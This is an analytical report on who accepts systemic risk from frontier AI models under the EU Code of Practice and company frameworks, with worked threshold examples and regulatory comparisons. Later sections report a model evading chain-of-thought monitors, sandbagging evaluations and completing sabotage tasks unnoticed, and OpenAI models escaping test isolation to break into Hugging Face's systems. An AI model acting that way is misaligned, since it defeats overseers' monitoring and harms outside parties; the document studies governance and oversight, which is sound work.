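Requiring both judgements also prevents some trade-offs. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast in a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and a risk of 10 in a million from each of the others would fail the old test but pass the new one. Under the Code, a company can't use a low risk of manipulation to offset an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, because it has to find each risk acceptable as well as the total.

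Finally, the company decides whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model. It may do so only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must take measures before proceeding. These include withholding or restricting the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to withdraw or recall it.

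The Code lets a company confirm its safety framework, which contains the criteria, as late as two weeks before it releases the model. By then, the company may already have most of the test results. A company that wants its criteria to restrain it should confirm them much earlier.

### How a margin decides the result

Suppose a company accepts a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model stays below tier 3 for cyber offence. Tier 3 begins at a score of 50% on a test of 250 hacking tasks. A new model solves 95 of the tasks, or 38%.

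This score depends partly on which tasks the company happened to include. The usual 95% margin for that kind of sampling error is

```
1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 250) ≈ 0.06
```

or 6 percentage points. The evaluators may also have failed to draw out everything the model can do. The Code suggests considering how accurate similar assessments were in the past, so the company checks its records. After it released its last four models, outsiders with better prompts and tools raised the scores by 1, 3, 4 and 8 points. One engineer wants to allow for the largest of these gains, while her colleague prefers the average.

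```
                      Largest gain    Average gain
Score                     38%             38%
Sampling error            + 6             + 6
Weak elicitation          + 8             + 4
Adjusted score            52%             48%
Tier 3 begins at          50%             50%
Result               not accepted      accepted
```

The engineers agree on the score, the threshold and the company's history. A rule engine can calculate either column correctly, but the result depends on which allowance a person chose.

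The company can't make that choice from the records alone. An allowance of 4 points would have been too small for one of the four earlier models, while an allowance of 8 would have covered all four. But if the new model resembles them, there is still a one-in-five chance that it will gain more than any of them did. Someone has to decide how often the company may underestimate a model, given what could happen when it does. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin where the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse, which favours the larger allowance here.

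Even with an allowance of 8 points, a statistician could reach the other result. A common way to combine independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

```
√(6² + 8²) = 10        38 + 10 = 48%, accepted
```

This method suits errors that can go in either direction, but weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is, so simple addition is more cautious. A company could easily present the choice of formula as a technical detail, even though it determines whether the model goes on sale.

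The example also leaves out improvements made after the test. If the company plans to give the model a new tool that would add 3 points, the average-gain column reaches 51% and the model fails. The Code requires a margin to account for later capability gains, among other things, so a company that makes no allowance for them should explain why.

If the model fails, the company could add the stronger safeguards it has planned for tier 3, assess the risk again and possibly still release the model. This might take months, so the choice between an allowance of 4 and one of 8 points could be worth a great deal of money. Anyone who already knows the score can see that an allowance below 6 will let the model pass. The company should therefore fix the allowance, and the way of combining it with the others, before anyone runs the test. That wouldn't help if people disputed the score itself, as they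 did with METR's time horizons.

### Reasons and the conditions that end them

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on it. Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, this report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators or others, such as governments, influenced that decision. Finally, it must give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

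For the invented model, a short version might read:

```
Reason:       adjusted score is 48%; tier 3 begins at 50%
Allowance:    4 points for elicitation, the average of four earlier gains
Reconsider:   if anyone raises the raw score to 44%
              if the model gets a tool it did not have in the test
              if a way around the safety filter becomes widely known
```

The 44% comes from the sampling error. With 6 points added, it reaches 50% even if no further elicitation is possible.

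An official who reads the second line can ask why the company used the average when one earlier model had gained twice as much. If the report contained only the word "accepted", she would have nothing to question. The conditions also limit the company's acceptance of the risk to this model, with these tools and safeguards, for as long as these facts remain true.

A rule engine can check every new test score against 44%, but a person would have to judge whether a way around the filter had become "widely known". People also have to notice changes the company didn't foresee, since the report lists only foreseeable ones.

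### Why an engine cannot accept a risk

Accepting a systemic risk means judging that a model's benefits justify exposing other people to some danger. Whoever makes that judgment on their behalf owes them reasons, and must be someone they can hold responsible if the reasons turn out to be bad. When a rule engine returns "accepted", it means only that a number satisfied a criterion. The engine can't owe anyone reasons or bear the consequences of a release.

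Practice in other industries suggests that the criterion involves values as well as engineering. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that industries and countries set for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The highest acceptable probability was one in a million per year and the lowest one in 100 billion. Some of this difference may reflect the benefits of each activity or what each limit covers, but better measurement wouldn't remove it.

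Dutch nuclear regulation is an example of how a formula can contain a moral view. For accidents that kill 10 × N people, the limit is a probability of 10^−5 / N² per year:

| Deaths | N | Dutch limit per year | Limit if only expected deaths mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |

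The right-hand column keeps the average number of deaths per year constant. The Dutch limit for 1,000 deaths is a hundred times stricter because the regulator considers one very large accident worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. A rule engine could apply either column correctly, but neither can be derived from facts about reactors.

An advanced language model can draft a justification for accepting a risk, perhaps a better one than a tired executive would write, and a company may learn from it. But people harmed by an attack can't dismiss the model, sue it or require it to explain itself to a court. Although a company's executives may escape all of this in practice, others can at least demand an answer from them. If an executive adopts the model's draft as her own reasons, she has accepted the risk, even though the model helped her.

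### The board that accepted in advance

A defender of automation can grant all of this and still object. Suppose a board studies the dangers, weighs them against the benefits, adopts the 50% criterion with a fixed margin and instructs the engine to release every model that passes. The board has made the value judgement, can give its reasons and will answer for the results. On this view, the board has already accepted the risk of every model that passes, so nobody needs to decide again.

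Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody reconsiders that limit before each flight. Criteria set in advance, like other fixed triggers, are also harder to argue away after an inconvenient result.

The objection shows that somebody can accept the risk of a release without a person examining that release. It doesn't show that the engine accepted the risk, because it assumes that the board did so earlier, when it adopted the rule. The board could not later blame the engine for a release that its own rule required.

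Whether the board really accepted the risk of a particular model depends on how much it knew when it adopted the rule. For a routine update, it probably knew enough. If a company retrains a model to correct its grammar, keeps the same tools and safeguards, and sees the hacking score rise from 30% to 31%, the board's earlier reasons still apply. Its acceptance is more doubtful for models that differ from those it had in mind.

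The board may have adopted criteria for hacking and biological weapons, but the new model also has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test. The engine has no rule for it, so the model passes. The board knew and accepted that its list might be incomplete, but it never weighed this danger against the benefits. Its acceptance of the risk was therefore hardly informed, but it is still responsible for the release, just as someone who signs a blank cheque may have to pay whatever amount another person fills in.

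**Interacting risks.** Suppose an attack requires someone to trick an administrator into revealing a password and then exploit a software flaw. Without the model, an attacker succeeds at each step 10% of the time. With it, he succeeds at each step 30% of the time:

```
Without the model:   0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
With the model:      0.3 × 0.3 = 9%
```

An engine that assesses manipulation and hacking separately finds a threefold increase in each, which might be acceptable. But an attack that combines the two has become nine times as likely to succeed. The Code's overall judgement should catch this, but Ziosi and colleagues describe that part of current practice as underdeveloped. In their frameworks, developers mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't state how to combine them. A simple weighted sum of the two scores would also miss the multiplication.

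The risk from a model can change after release. Users may find ways around the safeguards, and the company may add tools. The risk can also change even if the model doesn't, for instance if criminals start to use it or hospitals improve their defences. A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond by restricting or withdrawing it. If the company publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies, so it needs to think about future uses beforehand.

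Accepting risk in advance is sound for the range of cases that the board understood, but quickly becomes less so outside that range. A board can build this limit into its rule by letting the engine pass only updates to models the board has already reviewed, with the same tools and safeguards, for perhaps no more than six months. The engine would return "outside the accepted range" for everything else. It would also return this result once a person had reported an ability that the tests weren't designed to measure. The board would then have to decide whether to accept the risk.

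Koessler and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for a different reason. They argue that risk thresholds (limits on the likelihood and severity of harm) should inform high-stakes decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. If estimates improve, companies could rely on thresholds more, which would strengthen the case for accepting risk in advance, although the board would still be the one accepting it.

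### How other fields accept risk

US federal agencies already separate automated checks, expert advice and risk acceptance when they put a computer system into operation. In the "authorize" step of the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the US standards agency, a senior official must determine whether the security and privacy risk is acceptable. The stated purpose of this step is accountability. NIST defines this *authorizing official* as someone with the authority to formally assume responsibility for operating the system at an acceptable level of risk.

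The authorizing official receives a package with a security and privacy plan, assessment reports and a schedule for fixing weaknesses. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) assigns supporting tasks to other people. The agency's senior security officer, for example, maintains automated tools that support authorization and advises on whether the risk is acceptable. The official may delegate much of the preparatory work to a representative, but not the acceptance of risk. Companies can also adopt this approach, since NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), the guide to the framework, allows voluntary use outside government.

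This division of labour would transfer well to an AI company, but the risk is distributed differently. An agency official decides mostly about risks to the agency's own operations and property, though also about risks to individuals. An AI company earns the revenue from a frontier model, but when the model helps an attacker, most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

The procedure for medical devices is closer to the Code's. Under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for these devices, a manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance. It reduces the risks, then judges each residual risk and the overall residual risk. If a risk fails the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. An insulin pump, for instance, may occasionally deliver a wrong dose and still be acceptable because untreated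 diabetes is far more dangerous.

A patient who bears the risk of a medical pump usually also receives its benefit, and can refuse the device after a doctor explains the risk. People who depend on a hospital's computers can't refuse the release of a model that might help someone attack those computers. A pump also has a defined purpose and a limited number of ways to fail, while a general-purpose model has neither.

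British safety law adds a duty to keep reducing risks even after they fall below an absolute limit. Koessler and colleagues trace the test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974. They report that, for the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

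Suppose a plant in this middle range could install a valve that halves the yearly probability of an accident that would kill ten people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years, the valve would prevent

```
10 × (0.0001 − 0.00005) × 20 = 0.01 deaths on average
```

If the operator values each prevented death at 2 million pounds, the benefit is 20,000 pounds. A valve that costs 30,000 pounds costs more than that, but not grossly more, so the operator should install it. If the valve cost 2 million pounds, the operator probably would not have to. Critics call ALARP vague and say it can stifle innovation, and the example shows why people can dispute where "grossly" begins. But ALARP requires the operator to consider adding another safeguard even when the plant already meets the absolute limit. Under a criterion based only on risk tiers, a company might stop looking for cheap safeguards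 once its model had passed.

An AI company that tried the same calculation would lack the first two probabilities, which is the main weakness of all these comparisons. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past incidents, so risk estimates rely mostly on models and expert opinion, which are less reliable. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a catastrophe happens less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years of operation without one. Nuclear engineers can't wait that long for a single design either, but they can estimate the risk from the recorded failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, which many plants have used for decades. AI developers have no comparable record for the parts of a frontier model, and they replace their models too quickly to collect one.

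Developers sometimes present a safety case instead of statistics. This is a structured argument that combines claims and evidence to show that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Several industries rely on safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that the method suits mature technologies. It can't rule out unknown risks, and a well-organised document may make people feel safer than they should. A safety case is useful to an executive who has to accept a risk mainly because she can see the assumptions her decision depends on.

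### Who should set the criteria

The Code lets each company write its own acceptance criteria and requires it to justify them to the AI Office. In many older industries, the regulator sets the limit on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Soon afterwards, Koessler and colleagues found that companies were defining dangerous capabilities without stating how much risk they were willing to accept. They recommended that companies first define risk thresholds, then use these to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. But they thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds.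 They also thought regulators had better incentives than companies, because the harm falls mainly on society.

Later work mostly agrees on the goal. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk from AI systems that society is willing to accept, and argues that regulators should, in principle, set this level through democratically legitimate processes. Until they do, developers should set and document their own, after consulting the public and seeking guidance from regulators. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) addresses its proposals to both industry and government, and includes a part on putting thresholds into regulation.

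Companies have some claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. They know their models best, and a legislature may take years to agree on a numerical limit that new models make obsolete. Regulators would also need considerable expertise to verify a company's estimates case by case. But as Koessler and colleagues observe, governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. Knowing a model well also doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk other people should bear.

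The safety frameworks companies have written so far give little reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, which the evaluation called "vague and discretionary". The developer also had no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The evaluation recommended that the company state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. A company that won't do this still releases models at some level of risk, but outsiders can't tell what that level is.

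Separate criteria can also allow the total risk to grow without any company breaking its own rule. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers now assess marginal risk, the difference a new model makes compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model. Suppose every company accepts an increase of up to 0.25 percentage points in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, measured against the latest model on the market. If five successive releases each add 0.2 points, every company meets its criterion, but the yearly chance rises by one percentage point. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the total risk or by setting a common baseline that doesn't change with each release.

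Government limits would have problems of their own. Countries might set very different limits, as they have for other dangers, even though an attacker can use a model developed in one country against a hospital in another. A strict numerical limit would also give companies a reason to underestimate their risks, so the regulator would have to check their estimates or require independent assessors.

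The most convincing arrangement divides the decision between a public authority and the company, much as British safety law does. The authority sets the level of risk that no company may exceed, because that decision concerns everyone exposed to the danger. Below that level, the company must still show that it has taken every reasonable safeguard and decide whether the particular model justifies the remaining risk. A public limit would give the company's rule engine a better threshold to check against, but the company could still refuse to release a model that met it, so releasing one would remain its own decision.

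## Who answers for the acceptance

If a company releases a model and an attacker later uses it against a hospital, the patients will want to know who decided that the danger was acceptable. "The company" may be a correct legal answer, but many people contribute to a company's decision, and each may believe somebody else is making it.

### Accountability, cause and liability

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question the explanation and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it in much this way in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and called the person or body asking the questions a "forum". A board, a regulator or a court can be a forum. An executive who defends a release in a blog post has explained it, but she isn't accountable to readers who can't question her or impose consequences.

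Accountability differs from causal responsibility, which concerns what caused a harm, and from legal liability, which concerns who must pay or face punishment. In the hospital case, the attacker caused the harm, and an engineer contributed by leaving a gap in the model's filter. A court might order the company to pay damages. The executive who approved the release may have contributed less than the engineer and may owe the hospital nothing, but she still has to explain to her board why she thought the risk was worth taking.

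Her board can also question her about a release that harmed nobody, because she should have had good reasons when she decided. Liability for damages usually begins only after a harm, and for systemic risk that may be too late. If an attack causes 50 billion euros in losses and the company is worth 10 billion, the victims can't recover most of their losses, even if the company is clearly liable.

### The Code's four responsibilities

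The Code of Practice deals with accountability inside the company. Under Commitment 8, in the European Commission's text, signatories must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. They must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The Code distinguishes four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that companies can adopt:

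| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research, product development or similar work, and managers below them |
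| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking that work, including by carrying out risk assessments | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Informing the board whether the company's processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit team and outside help as appropriate |

The executives in the second row own the risk because their work creates it. A head of product influences what a model can do and when it goes on sale, so she is well placed to make it safer. But she may lose a bonus if the launch is late. The Code therefore bars the executive who monitors the risk from also being responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create it.

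The Code allows some flexibility in this separation. It presumes that a company has met the measure if it adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate to its risks. A company that combines the two jobs loses the presumption, but it can still argue that it has allocated responsibilities clearly in a way that suits its structure. For smaller companies, the Code doesn't repeat the separation rule, and a single board member may hold the main responsibility for oversight.

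A larger gap is that the Code doesn't assign the decision to accept a risk to any of the four roles. It requires "Signatories", which are companies, to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. A company could fill every role in the table with capable people and still have nobody who had personally decided to release the model. The company must describe in its report to the AI Office how it made the decision, and it must keep track of key decisions to show the Office on request. An official can ask who made the decision, but the Code doesn't require the company to volunteer a name.

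A board can question an executive only about dangers it has heard of, so accountability also depends on what staff feel able to report. The Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. The experts who led the drafting considered current legal protection for whistleblowers too limited and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel.

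### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is more specific than the Code because it identifies who accepts the risk. Evaluators send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and recommends release, further testing or stronger protection. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, then makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that the committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter.

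On paper, the chief executive is accountable to the board, which can question him and overturn his decision. The advisory group is much less independent. The leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The leadership can also decide without the group's participation, a rule OpenAI included so that the group could not block a decision by delaying it. There is a reasonable case for this, since advisers with a veto would be deciding rather than advising. But it also lets a chief executive release a model before hearing an unwelcome recommendation, and only the board could then intervene.

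For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluation results and its reasons for the decision, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, but employees may request a summary, subject to limits for sensitive information. Employees could therefore learn that the chief executive had overruled the group when the public might never find out.

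In the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models there, also oversees systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under the Code and California's SB 53. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The public document names no executive who owns, monitors or provides assurance on systemic risks, although the full framework behind it must describe how the company allocates those responsibilities.

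The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions, and under that framework the chief executive decides. It doesn't explain whether the Irish directors could stop a European release he had approved. If they can't, they have to answer to European regulators for a decision they don't control.

OpenAI is also changing its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels in the framework. According to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers.

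The post adds that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 text, the group reviewed the reports on every deployment the framework covered. The weaker wording could reflect the larger number of reviews, many of which may be minor. But OpenAI should specify which decisions the group has to see and who makes the others.

Other companies have divided the decision differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 gave it jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who could check each other, though each could also blame the other afterwards. If they decided to proceed, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, before acting on it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 left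 approval to the appropriate corporate governance function without identifying one, so outsiders could not tell whom to question. Both companies have since revised these texts.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first release of a model at its highest danger level is a good test of these arrangements. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that its new model, Astra, might have a Critical level of cyber capability. At this level, a model can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold to work out further safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed a two-week pause in part of its training,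 which it attributed to both Astra and a July security incident. The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. It was still working on the revision in mid-August, and its announcements of 1 and 3 September don't mention a new edition. It therefore seems to have accepted its first Critical-level risk under rules it had expected to update beforehand.

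OpenAI's announcements don't identify who decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". If OpenAI followed its own framework, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designated made the decision, but readers have to infer this from a document published more than a year earlier.

The evidence of danger was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

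However, OpenAI had improved its safeguards. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters and monitoring would catch some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it generates before it answers, and Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

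OpenAI countered that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions in other tests. But if a model can hide what it is doing, its good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence, particularly when it may recognise that it is being tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the detailed report on the model, now acknowledges much of this. Its change log shows that OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations on 9 September to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the model's awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring. This describes the problem fairly, but a director questioning the release on 3 September would have wanted to read it then.

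Outsiders tested some of the safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, worked with OpenAI on tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model. In August, OpenAI had also committed to working with governments and safety institutes to deploy such models responsibly. These outside experts can find faults in the evidence, but they don't review the judgement that the remaining risk was worth taking. The board committee could review that judgement, though OpenAI didn't mention in its two September announcements whether the committee had done so.

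A dispute about staffing makes the decision harder to assess. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, the company disbanded the team only weeks before it had to assess its first Critical model. Outsiders can't easily establish which account is true, but the board could ask who carried out the assessment.

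### A model held back and a rating of "low"

OpenAI gave the public much less information about a decision not to release. In its November post, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company didn't say who made the decision or which standard the model had failed to meet. The Code wouldn't necessarily have led to a fuller account, because signatories have to report on a model only before they place it on the market.

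When a company withholds a model from customers, outsiders have less reason to demand an explanation, because customers can't misuse a model they can't reach. But the company can still test or use the model internally. Somebody is then accepting a risk without a launch or a published report to draw attention to it.

A reassuring rating can obscure the decision to accept a risk. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". That rating is an estimate, and someone at Anthropic still had to judge that the risk was low enough to release the model. If the rating later proves wrong, the people who produced it should explain their evidence, and whoever approved the release should explain why they relied on it and how much error they allowed for.

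### When internal testing harms an outsider

An AI model can put outsiders at risk before anyone releases it, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, learned in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were operating under reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only.

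Hugging Face itself detected and contained the attack. The week after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had been responsible. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the tests and could not have refused, so OpenAI had imposed on it part of whatever risk OpenAI had accepted for itself.

Company frameworks that concentrate on releases can miss this kind of risk. The 2025 Preparedness Framework ties most of its decisions to deployments, including internal deployments of some powerful systems, though OpenAI may add a checkpoint during development if it expects a severe risk. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal ones. The Code is broader because its acceptance test also applies to development. A company that switches off safeguards for a test therefore needs someone to accept the risk, including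 the risk to people outside the company.

OpenAI has since changed how it stops a dangerous run. Automated monitors examine the models' activity and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

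Using a trigger here is sensible because a needless pause does far less harm than a break-in at another company. But these rules cover only who can stop a test. Someone also has to approve the test, and should answer for that approval if the monitors fail.

OpenAI promised to take its review of the incident to its advisory group and the board's safety committee. Both can demand explanations. Hugging Face, which has no seat on either, can ask OpenAI for one and perhaps go to court. People outside a company generally need a regulator if they want someone to examine the company's decision before it harms them.

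### What the AI Office reviews

No provider needs the AI Office's approval to release a general-purpose model. Signatories of the Code must give the Office their safety report by the time they place the model on the market. They may deliver it up to 15 business days later if the Office believes they are acting in good faith, but they must first send an interim version with their reasons for accepting the risk. Customers may therefore use a model for three weeks before the Office receives the full report.

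If the Office then finds a serious problem, it can order the provider to restrict or recall the model. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher:

```
Turnover           3% of turnover     Maximum fine
€200 million       €6 million         €15 million
€20 billion        €600 million       €600 million
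```

The Commission can impose these fines if a provider breaches the Act's duties, supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the maximum is not the usual penalty. The Commission fines the company, not the executive who accepted the risk, and whether she faces consequences depends on her board.

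When the Office reads a company's report and does nothing, it hasn't necessarily decided to accept the risk, even though it knows roughly what the risk is and has the power to object. The official responsible may not have finished reading, or the Office may have had more urgent cases. Its silence doesn't prevent it from acting against the model later, and it doesn't move the company's responsibility to the Office.

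Under Article 93 of the Act, the Office comes closer to accepting a risk. If its evaluation of a model raises serious concerns, it can discuss them with the provider, which may offer to add safeguards. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Officials who make this declaration have examined a particular risk and decided not to demand more, and they should be able to explain why. Even then, the provider chooses whether to keep selling the model, and it must respond if the risk changes.

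Some regulators in other fields accept risks much more directly. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has judged that its benefits outweigh its risks. If patients later die of a side effect, the agency has to defend its own judgement as well as examine the company's. The AI Act gives no authority that role for frontier models, so the primary decision stays with the company, which has the strongest commercial reason to accept the risk.

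### American laws and voluntary promises

California's SB 53 gives the state a narrower role. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no standard for how much risk that framework may allow.

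Suppose one developer promises not to release a model if it adds more than a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and another sets its limit at 1%. Both release models with an estimated risk of 0.5%. The first has broken its framework and may have to pay, while the second has complied. A cautious company takes on more legal risk by making a strict promise, unless customers or regulators reward it. In Europe, the AI Office could ask the second developer to justify its limit.

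For developers above SB 53's threshold of 500 million dollars in annual revenue, a penalty of 1 million dollars is at most 0.2% of that revenue. New York's RAISE Act sets maximum penalties of 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. If a month's delay would cost a company 50 million dollars in sales, these penalties alone are unlikely to persuade an executive to wait. An investigation might do more, because she would have to explain her decision under questioning.

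Illinois takes another approach in SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028. Independent auditors can discover that a company skipped a test or ignored its own criteria. But an annual audit usually comes after the decisions it examines. If a company releases a model in February and the auditors arrive the following January, customers will have used the model for eleven months. An auditor who finds that the company followed its procedure hasn't accepted the risk either, because her task is to check the company's conduct.

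Two California bills show how much depends on the auditors themselves. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would set rules for their conduct. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify AI models, giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence would weaken one way of holding developers to account, so certifiers would need to answer for their own mistakes. If developers could choose among competing certifiers, each certifier would also have a reason to be lenient.

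The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and a company that breaks its promises under it faces no legal penalty. Publicity might still embarrass the company, but a promise is worth more to people exposed to a risk if someone can investigate whether the company kept it.

OpenAI's later and more ambitious proposal is for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers how far such systems should go to be a decision for society.

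This would move part of the acceptance decision out of the company, a real change from existing laws. But InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Until someone settles these questions, a developer would not have to demonstrate its safeguards to anyone in particular.

The suggested measure would also be hard to check. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI published because they came from its own internal code. A regulator that used them to restrain OpenAI would have to trust the company's own figures.

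### One name or a committee

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her argument is a reason to be cautious about solving the problem of accountability as some people would, by requiring every company to name one officer who accepts the risk.

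One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Many accounts blamed the operators for the mistakes that followed, although the control room's designers had given them misleading information.

An AI company could create the same problem with a "frontier risk officer" who signs every release. Suppose she receives the evaluation report two days before a launch that the chief executive has already announced. She has no staff to repeat a test, and her predecessor lost his job after asking for a delay. If she signs and an attack follows, the company can dismiss her and present this as accountability, while the chief executive, who controlled the date and the budget, keeps his job.

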